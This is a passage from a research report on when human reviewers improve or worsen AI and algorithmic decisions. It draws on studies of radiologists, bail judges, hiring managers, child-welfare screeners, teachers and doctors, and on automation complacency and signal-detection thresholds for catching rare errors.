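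For much AI work the objection is correct. A reviewer can run a program's tests, recalculate an invoice or confirm that a schedule gives nobody two shifts at once. Catching a wrong statistic in the game and conveyor study did not require redoing the agents' work. Relins and Birks's claim that verification means repeating the analysis does not hold for tasks like these. As AI takes on more of them, organisations can reasonably accept a lot of its work after easy checks.

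However, each of these examples has a complete standard of correctness, so an answer that passes the check is right in every respect that matters. Multiplying 83 by 97 gives 8,051, and no further context could make them the wrong factors. The maintenance plan also has a written standard, which requires that jobs not overlap, that the crew's hours add up, and that the pumps in service meet the town's demand. The plan meets all three requirements, since the backup's capacity in the log is more than enough, but it fails the unwritten requirement that the backup actually work. A missing-context error is by definition one that passes the written check, so doing that check faster or more thoroughly cannot reveal it.

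A task may lack a complete standard even when it seems to have one. Relins and Birks cite 2025 work by Rein, who tested general-purpose models on programming tasks with automated tests and found that code that passed was often unfit for use. Newer models write better code, but part of the problem was that the tests did not cover everything users cared about. Similarly, a proof-checking program can confirm that a formal proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to confirm that the statement matches what the mathematicians meant.

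Reviewers can often quickly apply standards that were never written down, provided that the output shows the relevant feature. A diner can tell that a soup is too salty without being able to cook, and Collins's master baker can judge a loaf at a glance. A burnt crust is visible, but a maintenance plan looks the same whether or not the backup pump works.

Checking does become easy again once somebody states the missing fact. Even a reviewer with no experience of pumps can confirm in seconds that a plan does not rely on the backup. A check can also go beyond the output. If the plant requires someone to run every standby pump under full load before an overhaul, the test will reveal the fault even if nobody remembers the storm. But such a rule covers only the kinds of problems its writers thought of, and a person has to go to the pump house to carry it out.

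## Whether people improve AI decisions when they know something the AI does not

A reviewer who knows about the backup pump still has to decide whether that fact should outweigh the AI's recommendation. People often make a formula's decisions worse by acting on something extra they know, and psychologists have studied this since long before modern AI.

### The broken leg

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared the judgement of clinicians with the results of simple formulas. He imagined an equation that uses a professor's age, academic subject and introversion to predict whether he will go to the cinema tonight. The equation gives a probability of 90%, but if the family doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken his leg, no sensible person would still rely on it.

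The override is justified because a broken leg makes the outcome nearly certain, whatever the professor's age or subject, and anyone can verify it. Broken legs are also so rare that the data behind the equation would contain few or no such cases, which means the equation could not have accounted for them. A backup pump that cuts out under load is a good example of the same kind of fact.

Most extra facts are weaker evidence than a broken leg. Suppose an AI makes yes-or-no decisions and is right 95% of the time, or 19 times for every mistake. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a reviewer should reverse a decision only after learning a fact that is more than 19 times as likely to turn up when the AI is wrong as when it is right. A broken leg easily meets that threshold. A claims handler's feeling that an applicant sounded evasive might be twice as common when the AI has wrongly approved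 a claim as when it has rightly approved one, but the odds would still be 9.5 to 1 that the AI was right. If the AI were right 99% of the time, the fact would have to be more than 99 times as likely when the AI is wrong.

People tend to mistake minor details for important exceptions. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, concluded that clinicians who were free to depart from a formula found too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumbered their right ones. Almost every case has something unusual about it, and a person looking closely can usually turn that into a reason for an override. Reviewers also rarely learn that an override was wrong, since nobody finds out whether a cancelled maintenance plan would have worked.

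### How good corrections can lower accuracy

Suppose the AI is right in 95% of cases. Reviewers rightly override it in 1% of all cases and wrongly override it in 4%. Final accuracy is then

95% + 1% − 4% = 92%.

With review, errors rise from five in every hundred cases to eight. Reviewers do catch one real mistake in every hundred cases, so they may sincerely believe that the review is working. But review raises accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right, and here only one in five is. If reviewers were told to override half as often and dropped good and bad overrides in equal proportion, accuracy would rise only to 93.5%, still below the 95% the AI achieves alone.

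But accuracy weights every case equally, and some mistakes may cost more than others. Suppose a bad overhaul plan would cut off the town's water and cost $200,000, while postponing a sound plan would cost $5,000. In a hundred plans, the one right override would save $200,000 and the four wrong ones would cost $20,000 in total, so the plant should keep its reviewers even though they make more mistakes than the AI.

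*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people and AI working together with each working alone. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Compared with the better of the two, combinations did worse on tasks where people had to decide something and better on tasks that involved creating content. They also tended to do better when the person was better than the AI, and worse when the AI was better.

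This analysis is now mostly of historical interest, because it covers systems much weaker than today's. If the pattern still holds, stronger AI would make losses on decision tasks more common. But the average is a poor guide to cases where the person knows something the AI does not, because an experiment that gives both the same material contains no such cases.

### A test for information the algorithm lacks

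Comparing an expert's accuracy with an algorithm's cannot settle whether the expert knows something the algorithm does not. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) explain why with a small model in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. An outcome depends on two variables, X and U, plus chance. The algorithm uses the precise value of X but has no access to U, while the expert observes both but considers only whether each is above or below average. The algorithm can easily be more accurate, yet the expert's prediction still contains information about U that no algorithm restricted to X could supply.

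Their test looks for that information without anyone having to say what U is. Write Y for the outcome and Ŷ for the expert's prediction. If the expert adds nothing to the recorded data, then Y and Ŷ are independent once X is known. The procedure has four steps:

1. Pair up cases that look identical, or nearly so, in the data available to the algorithm.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two predictions.
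3. Count the errors in the resulting set of predictions, and repeat the coin tosses many times.
4. Compare the expert's real error count with the shuffled ones.

An expert who had only the recorded data would predict about as accurately after the swaps as before. If the expert's real predictions are more accurate than nearly all of the shuffled sets, the expert can tell apart cases that the algorithm cannot.

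The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency departments with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score, uses nine facts, such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient later needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as correct if the patient neither died nor returned to hospital within those 30 days.

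| Who or what decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Share of serious cases admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The test showed that the doctors knew something beyond the nine facts. In 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine, swapping the doctors' decisions would have made them worse in 42 pairs and better in two. Chance would produce a result that lopsided less than once in a thousand attempts. In the other 956 pairs, a swap changed nothing because the doctors had treated both patients alike or both had the same outcome. Judged by accuracy alone, however, the hospital might as well have automated the decision, because the doctors were cautious and a simple cut-off on the score would have admitted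 fewer people while missing only slightly more serious cases.

Much of that extra information may be ordinary. For example, the score ignores whether a patient takes blood thinners, which a doctor can find out by asking and a hospital could add to a database. So the test shows that doctors had information missing from the nine inputs, but not how much of it was tacit context. It also doesn't show that a doctor who sees the score should feel free to override it. Alur and colleagues treat a positive result as a necessary condition for people to add value, but someone still has to find a way to combine the doctor's information with the score.

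*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, who intervene in students' lives as well as making predictions about them. It checks whether advisers' actions are still related to students' later results after accounting for the administrative data. This relationship is harder to interpret because the actions may themselves change the results. If tutoring helped every student equally, for example, tutored students would do better even if advisers had chosen them at random. The paper therefore treats the relationship as necessary, but not sufficient, to show that advisers chose the right students.

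### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

A radiology experiment comes closest to measuring separately the value of extra information and how well people combine it with an AI's output. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays. The screen always showed the X-ray, and the researchers randomly varied whether it also showed an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history contained the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI had learned from X-rays alone, and the radiologists knew this.

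Agarwal and colleagues ran three versions of the experiment, using cases from 324 past patients at Stanford. In the largest, 159 radiologists each read 60 cases once, 15 under each condition. In another, 33 radiologists in Vietnam each read 60 cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case so that they would forget the earlier reading. In the third, 35 radiologists each read 50 cases, first without the AI and then with it. The last two versions let the researchers see how the AI's prediction changed a radiologist's opinion of the same patient.

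Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers had five experienced chest specialists read every case and used their average opinion as the standard. The main results cover two broad findings, which are cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities around the heart. Radiologists estimated the probability of each finding, and the researchers measured how far each estimate was from the standard.

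Clinical history brought the radiologists a modest 4.0% closer to the standard on average. The specialists who set the standard had also seen the histories, which might account for some of the agreement, but the results were similar when the researchers built the standard from other participants' readings. The radiologists made some use of information that the AI lacked. They had that information on the screen, whereas a reviewer at the water plant would have to remember it.

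Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' own probabilities 18.3% closer to the AI's but did not improve the average reading, even though the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Readings improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. They got worse when the AI gave an intermediate probability, or when the radiologist, working alone, had been confident that nothing was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out. Having the clinical history as well made no detectable difference to how much the AI helped.

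To explain this, the researchers fitted a model of how the radiologists changed their minds. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a condition is present, because independent pieces of evidence then simply add up:

log-odds after seeing the AI = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log-odds from the radiologist's own reading)

A radiologist who combined the AI's evidence with their own perfectly would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and would count only what the AI added to their own reading. The best-fitting model put *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. That error alone would not have made their readings worse, because adjusting a reading too little in the right direction still brings it closer to the correct answer.

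The second error can do harm. The radiologists treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although the two overlap because both come from the same X-ray. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 50% chance. The AI, which has examined the same shadow, gives 30%. Since the AI's estimate is lower, the radiologist should probably come down a little. But 30% is well above the usual 10%, so a radiologist who treats it as fresh evidence will go up. Giving the AI's opinion full weight would raise the estimate from 50% to 79%. With the weights in the fitted model, it rises to about 59%, a smaller mistake in the same direction. Agarwal and colleagues found that ignoring the overlap pointed radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments, and the AI's help made those readings worse.

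This distinction matters for tacit context. A pump operator's memory of the storm does not overlap with the AI's reading of the log, so it deserves full weight. Her impression that the log looks worrying is mostly a second reading of the same log. Someone who feels uneasy about a plan may find it hard to tell whether the unease comes from what they remember or from what they have just read.

Radiologists with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more from the AI. Neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted which radiologists gained. In an interview for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025), Moehring describes a second experiment, in which fact-checkers saw an AI's estimate of the chance that a statement was true. They sometimes overrode the estimate even when it was 95%, mainly because they overrated their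 own information, whereas the radiologists mostly underrated the AI. Training that corrects one of these errors might do little to correct the other.

Moehring also stresses that both experiments used AI that classifies cases, and that generative AI has no such clear standard for how a person should combine its opinion with their own. For radiology, the researchers concluded that it is usually better to give a case to either the AI or a radiologist than to both, unless people can learn to avoid these errors.

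### Call screeners who saw the wrong score

Field evidence can be more encouraging. In August 2016, Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced a risk tool for its child-welfare hotline, where workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool combined hundreds of items from public records into a score from 1 to 20. For the highest-risk cases, workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

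Officials later discovered a fault that had fed some wrong inputs into the tool, often zeros in place of real counts. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to test whether workers had noticed wrong scores. Using data on 11,802 reports, they recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen.

Workers did not follow the wrong scores blindly. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those with a higher true score for investigation, and about 30% of the rest. Their suspicions were mostly sound, since the social workers who visited the families opened a case or provided services for more than half of the investigated cases with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the others. Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. When the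 tool wrongly flagged a case as requiring investigation, they sent it for investigation 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all cases flagged that way.

They still made some use of the tool. Among cases whose correctly calculated score fell in the top group, the investigation rate rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards.

The screeners had two advantages that many reviewers lack. First, they had access to what the caller had said, which the tool did not use, and to the correct figures in the county's records. Second, they had learned the job before the tool existed, and the researchers wondered whether people hired later would do as well. In this report's terms, the screeners were still operators, because they handled the case themselves and the score was only one part of it.

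The workers' decisions matched the corrected score better than the faulty one, but this does not show that they would have improved on a tool that worked. Any comparison with the records could also have revealed some of the errors. Some differences between the two scores arose because the facts of a case had changed since the call, for example when investigators identified a different person as the perpetrator.

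### Judges who override a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a tool that worked as intended. In a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, bail judges decide which defendants to release before trial. By law, they may consider only the risk of misconduct, which means failing to appear in court or being arrested again. An algorithm scores that risk and recommends release or detention. Judges overrode it in 18% of cases, including more than half of those where it recommended detention.

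Researchers cannot simply count the judges' mistakes, because someone in jail has no chance to miss a court date. A strict judge would also look good just by releasing few people. The study therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the study compared those defendants' misconduct with the misconduct expected if the algorithm had chosen the safest 80%. Cases were assigned to judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate what detained defendants would have done by looking at similar people whom a more lenient judge had released.

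On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than at random. But 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, so some people can improve its decisions even though overrides did harm on average.

The better judges had about as much experience as the others and similar politics, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often and for defendants who looked similar in the data, so a manager who watched only override rates could not have identified them. The researchers then built a second algorithm that imitated each group's decisions using only the recorded data. The better judges outperformed their imitation, which suggests that whatever they used beyond that data helped, while the weaker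 judges did worse than theirs.

In a survey, the better judges said they gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, and the weaker judges to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher toward low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release. This is close to a textbook case of mistaking an irrelevant event for a decisive fact that the AI lacks, because the offence was vivid but told the judges almost nothing about the current defendant.

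However, these judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally took less than five minutes and which the defendant attended by video from jail. The report included some facts that the algorithm ignored, such as a detailed description of the charges and any concerns noted by a pretrial officer. But the judges had little chance to learn anything that nobody had written down. Their record is strong evidence against letting distant reviewers overrule an algorithm whenever they choose, and weaker evidence about people who know a case at first hand.

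Fear of blame and public pressure can also affect whether judges override an algorithm. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. This is consistent with the idea that the recommendation gives judges some protection from blame if they release a defendant and things go wrong. Public pressure can change judges' decisions without making them more accurate. In a follow-up, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behavior.

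### Managers who hire against the test

A similar problem appears in hiring, where managers often believe they can judge a person in an interview. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) uses data from 15 firms that hired people for the same type of low-skilled service job, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked. The data from after the test's introduction cover about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers.

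The firms worried most about turnover, because the median worker left after 99 days, some of them spent in paid training. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about a quarter. The researchers then checked whether managers who went against the test's results more often did better or worse. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers.

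A manager with no green applicants has to hire a yellow one, so a yellow hire is not always an exception. For each hire, the study therefore counted one exception for every better-rated applicant the manager passed over, then divided the total by the largest number possible. Suppose four green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The manager passed over three greens to hire the yellow applicant, which makes three exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made eight, so the rate is 3/8, or about 38%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

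Managers who made exceptions more often hired people who left sooner, even when the managers worked at the same location and chose from similar applicants. Where the firms measured output per hour, the researchers found no sign that these managers were trading shorter stays for faster work. They concluded that many exceptions came from bias or error.

The finding could be exaggerated because the researchers saw who started work but not who received an offer. A manager whose green applicants all declined would appear to have made exceptions. The researchers tried to allow for this by comparing managers in similar conditions. The result is also an average, so some exceptions may have been excellent.

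These managers were recruiters who generally did not run the daily work. They could form an impression of an applicant in an interview, but they were unlikely to know that the night team had just lost its only Spanish speaker, as a shift supervisor might. That fact would be closer to a broken leg than a recruiter's sense that an applicant was keen. Hoffman and colleagues measured what happens when firms let recruiters overrule a test, which is a common practice, but their result should not settle how much a supervisor's knowledge would help.

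### The same mark with two labels

Even when reviewers have all the relevant facts, their corrections may depend on who supposedly made the mistake. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a mark of 5 out of 10 on a student's exercise. A checklist showed which of the five answers were right. Some teachers reviewed an exercise with four right answers, for which the fair mark was 8, and others reviewed one with a single right answer, for which it was 2. The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that the proposed mark came from a colleague, and told the rest that it came from an AI system.

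When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of about 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given it, and about 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the mark was too generous, the label made no statistically detectable difference.

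The teachers therefore raised an unfairly low mark by less when they believed an AI had given it. The effect appeared among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, although the differences between these groups and other teachers were uncertain. An employer that picks the most enthusiastic AI users as reviewers may be choosing people less inclined to correct the AI.

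The researchers attribute much of this effect to teachers' belief that the AI was competent. That explanation is tentative, because teachers on average rated the AI's ability below a colleague's, even for the harsh mark, and they gave these ratings after choosing their own mark. Physicians have also followed wrong AI advice in experiments, but that advice was often hard to check, whereas in this experiment anyone could work out the right answer by counting to five.

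The checklist kept the experiment controlled by excluding knowledge that teachers usually use when marking. Many of them pointed this out in their comments. One asked whether an AI could take account of a student's illness, or of lessons that never happened because the teacher was away. Another had to mark a girl who would be married off at 12 if she had to repeat the year. The exercise included none of this information, and some of it would be a reason to question an arithmetically correct mark. Schools rarely have a rule for how much such things should count, so if a teacher changed a mark because of them, it would be hard to say afterwards whether the override was right.

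## How attention to a mostly reliable system declines

The Greek teachers each reviewed one mark, so they had no time to get used to the system that supposedly gave it. A reviewer at work may see hundreds of outputs a month, nearly all of them right. In the worked example of the overhaul plan, the 0.8 chance that a reviewer pays attention was a guess. The true figure depends on how often the system has been right and what else the reviewer has to do.

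### Not looking, and looking without acting

Automation complacency and automation bias can lead to the same wrong approval in different ways. Suppose someone at the water plant has attached an electrician's invoice to the AI's overhaul plan, and the invoice shows that the backup pump failed twice in a month. A complacent reviewer, who is also answering the phone and approving timesheets, never opens the invoice. A reviewer with automation bias reads it but approves the plan anyway, assuming the AI has taken the failures into account.

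Complacency arises when tasks compete for a person's attention. Checking a system that has been right all week seems like the task that can most easily wait, and each uneventful day seems to confirm this. Automation bias arises when a person accepts the system's recommendation instead of working out the answer. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) calls the resulting mistakes errors of commission when people act on wrong advice and errors of omission when they fail to act because no alert came.

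Complacency and automation bias overlap, since someone can have an invoice open on the screen and hardly take it in. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that attention plays a central part in each. Both affected experts as well as novices. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once, and simple practice did not remove it. Automation bias affected teams as well as people working alone, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. Hiring experienced staff and telling them to be careful therefore had a poor record as a safeguard well before modern AI.

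### A flight simulation with an imperfect monitor

The classic evidence for complacency comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). In the experiment, 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability was the percentage of malfunctions it detected. For some participants it was constant, either low or high, and for others it alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

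After about 20 minutes, people with the steady routine were catching about a third of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about four-fifths among people whose routine kept changing. When monitoring was their only task, people did it very well, however reliable the routine was. They could evidently see the malfunctions when they looked, but they looked less when they also had two other tasks.

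Parasuraman and colleagues compared routines of steady reliability with routines of changing reliability, so their result suggests that predictability itself lets attention drift, even when the system is mediocre. The study also gives some hope for reviewers who have nothing else to do. But each session lasted only half an hour, which is about as long as Bainbridge thought anyone could watch a quiet display effectively. Many reviewers of AI output also have other work, such as treating patients or running a claims team, and fit their reviewing around it.

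### Rare errors

People often miss things they seldom encounter, even when they give a task their full attention. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping objects in images that resembled baggage X-rays. Volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% of the images did.

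Real searches can be even harder. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, North American screening finds three or four breast cancers per 1,000 women, whereas targets appear in half the images in a standard laboratory search. Particular signs of cancer are rarer than cancer itself. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs give the example of architectural distortion, a change in the pattern of breast tissue, which appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms. They analysed millions of searches from a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

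Missing-context errors probably resemble the rarest items in that game. Even if one maintenance plan in 50 is bad, each bad plan may have a different flaw, and a reviewer might see only one plan in a career that relies on a storm-damaged pump.

People miss rare targets partly because they adapt to the rarity. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that when targets are rare, people usually find fewer of them but also raise fewer false alarms. This suggests that they demand stronger evidence before reporting a target and give up sooner when they don't see one. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses were hasty, and that people often caught their own mistakes when they could correct their last answer. An "undo" button might therefore help a reviewer who clicks "approve" too soon,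 but not one who hasn't noticed a problem.

Rarity does not always increase misses. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such increase for rarer abnormalities, even among novices. The researchers suspected that their task was too easy, since people made few errors of any kind. If so, reviewers may keep catching obvious mistakes in AI output after they have stopped catching subtle ones.

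### When missing most errors is the best policy

When a reviewer misses most errors, some of the misses can come from a sensible adjustment to how rare errors are rather than from carelessness. Signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they raise an alarm, shows how large this effect can be.

Suppose each output has a score for how suspicious it looks to the reviewer. Correct outputs average 0 and wrong ones average *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"), and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The larger *d′* is, the less the two groups overlap. With *d′* = 2, a reviewer who saw one correct and one wrong output side by side would pick out the wrong one about 92% of the time.

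The reviewer flags every output that seems more suspicious than some threshold, *c*. A lower threshold catches more errors but also flags more correct work. The threshold that keeps the total cost of mistakes lowest is

*c* = *d′*/2 + ln(*β*)/*d′*

where *β* = ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

Here *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, ln is the natural logarithm, and a false alarm means flagging a correct output. The reviewer should flag an output only when it looks suspicious enough that the impression is at least *β* times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one. The same reasoning gave the threshold of 19 for overriding a system that is right 95% of the time. The reviewer then catches a share Φ(*d′* − *c*) of the errors and flags a share Φ(−*c*) of the correct outputs, where Φ(*z*) is the proportion of the area under a standard bell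 curve that lies below *z*.

If half the outputs are wrong and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, *β* is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The best threshold is then 1, and the reviewer catches Φ(1), or 84%, of the errors. If only 2% are wrong, *β* is 0.98/0.02 = 49. The threshold rises to about 2.95, and the same reviewer, with the same eyesight, knowledge and effort, catches Φ(−0.95), or about 17%.

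| Outputs that are wrong | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Best threshold | Errors caught per 1,000 outputs | Correct outputs flagged per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 1.00 | 421 of 500 (84%) | 79 |
| 2% | Equal | 2.95 | 3 of 20 (17%) | 2 |
| 2% | 10 times | 1.79 | 12 of 20 (58%) | 36 |
| 2% | 49 times | 1.00 | 17 of 20 (84%) | 155 |
| 2% | 100 times | 0.64 | 18 of 20 (91%) | 255 |

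If misses and false alarms are equally bad and 2% of outputs are wrong, the ideal reviewer makes about 18 mistakes of either kind per 1,000 outputs, compared with 20 for approving everything unread. A reviewer who kept the threshold at 1 would catch 17 of the 20 errors but make about 159 mistakes in all. On these assumptions, review is hardly worth doing, and a reviewer who approves nearly everything is behaving sensibly.

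Where an employer insists on human review, a miss usually does more harm than a false alarm. If it is 49 times as harmful, the best reviewer again catches 84% of errors, but about nine in ten flags will be false alarms, and somebody has to deal with them. The consequences that matter to a reviewer may also differ from those that matter to the organisation. A bad overhaul would leave the town without water, while the reviewer might mainly notice the form to fill in after each override and the irritated engineer on the phone. A threshold that suits the reviewer can therefore be far too high for the town.

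*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a larger reward than common ones. When reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger effect. This suggests that people adjust less to the stakes than the formula recommends, although a payment in an experiment is a weak substitute for the stakes of a flooded street or a missed tumour.

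None of this helps a reviewer who has never heard about the storm. That reviewer's *d′* for the faulty overhaul plan is 0, so with a lower threshold they would still flag good and bad plans at the same rate. The calculation also treats *d′* as fixed, but people who stop searching sooner take in less information, which could lower *d′* as well as raise the threshold.

### Doctors who received flawed advice

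In several recent experiments with doctors, errors were common, so rarity cannot explain why the doctors missed them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes a trial held between June and August 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They could use conventional sources and, if they chose, diagnostic suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six patients.

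*Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, described the planned errors as subtle but detectable by trained doctors. Three assessors marked the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given partly flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The flawed advice also reduced the share of first-choice diagnoses that were correct from 90.5% to 76.1%.

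These averages include the three patients for whom both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the raw gap on the other three was about 23 points in reasoning and 29 in first-choice diagnosis. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT.

The course evidently did not protect the doctors fully, but the trial cannot show whether it helped, because every participant had taken it. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but that matters little here because the researchers wrote the errors themselves, and a newer model's mistakes might be just as plausible and less frequent.

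### Sixty patients and a meaningless label

The doctors in Pakistan did not learn how their patients fared. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether feedback would expose a faulty system, in two experiments with 223 people who said they were physicians. Each participant treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of them highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 less sensitive. For each patient, the participant decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

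In the first experiment, with 105 participants, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whether or not they were labelled "highly sensitive". Participants still gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They later rated its effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, giving averages of 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, the difference between the two recovery rates.

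In the second experiment, with 118 participants, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Participants gave it to 78% of the patients with the favourable label and 37% of the others. The correct effectiveness rating was zero, but they rated the drug at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second.

The participants misjudged the drug partly because of their own choices. In the first experiment, the average participant left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show much about what happens without the drug. A reviewer who nearly always approves has the same difficulty, because few cases show what happens without approval. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because in the second experiment the average participant left about 19 of the "less sensitive" patients untreated and could see them recover as often as the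 11 or so who got the drug.

Vinas and colleagues consider a more charitable interpretation. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and these doctors knew nothing about the disease or how the AI had been tested, so deferring to the label at first was reasonable. Rating a useless drug at nearly 50 after seeing 60 outcomes is harder to defend. Still, people often credit useless treatments when most patients get better anyway, and the same team had earlier found similar results when members of the public saw labels that were not attributed to AI. Much of the effect may therefore have little to do with AI.

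### Heart sounds and a failing system

A trial published in November 2026 comes closer to the situation of a trusted system going wrong. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They describe the participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The others were 19 residents, who practise under supervision, and 11 experienced physicians.

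Participants learned that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. They then heard 40 recordings, half of them abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The researchers had edited the AI's recommendations so that nine out of ten were right in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block they also paired each recording's sound with the visual display of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong.

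Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard each recording. The other half used a form of cognitive forcing: they listened, recorded their own classification and their confidence in it, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Everyone could replay the recordings as often as they liked. Every five recordings, participants rated how much they trusted the system.

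In the first block, participants averaged 81% correct, below the 90% they would have scored by always accepting the AI's answer. By the last block, their average had fallen to 58%. Always accepting the AI's answer in that block would have scored zero, so participants did reject some of its answers. But from the second block onward, they were less accurate with the AI than the judge-first group was in its unassisted first answers. Those first answers did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, so tiredness probably does not explain the decline.

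Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible standards for successful oversight. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. While the system worked well, participants using it did no better than the AI alone, and once it stopped working well, they did worse than a person alone.

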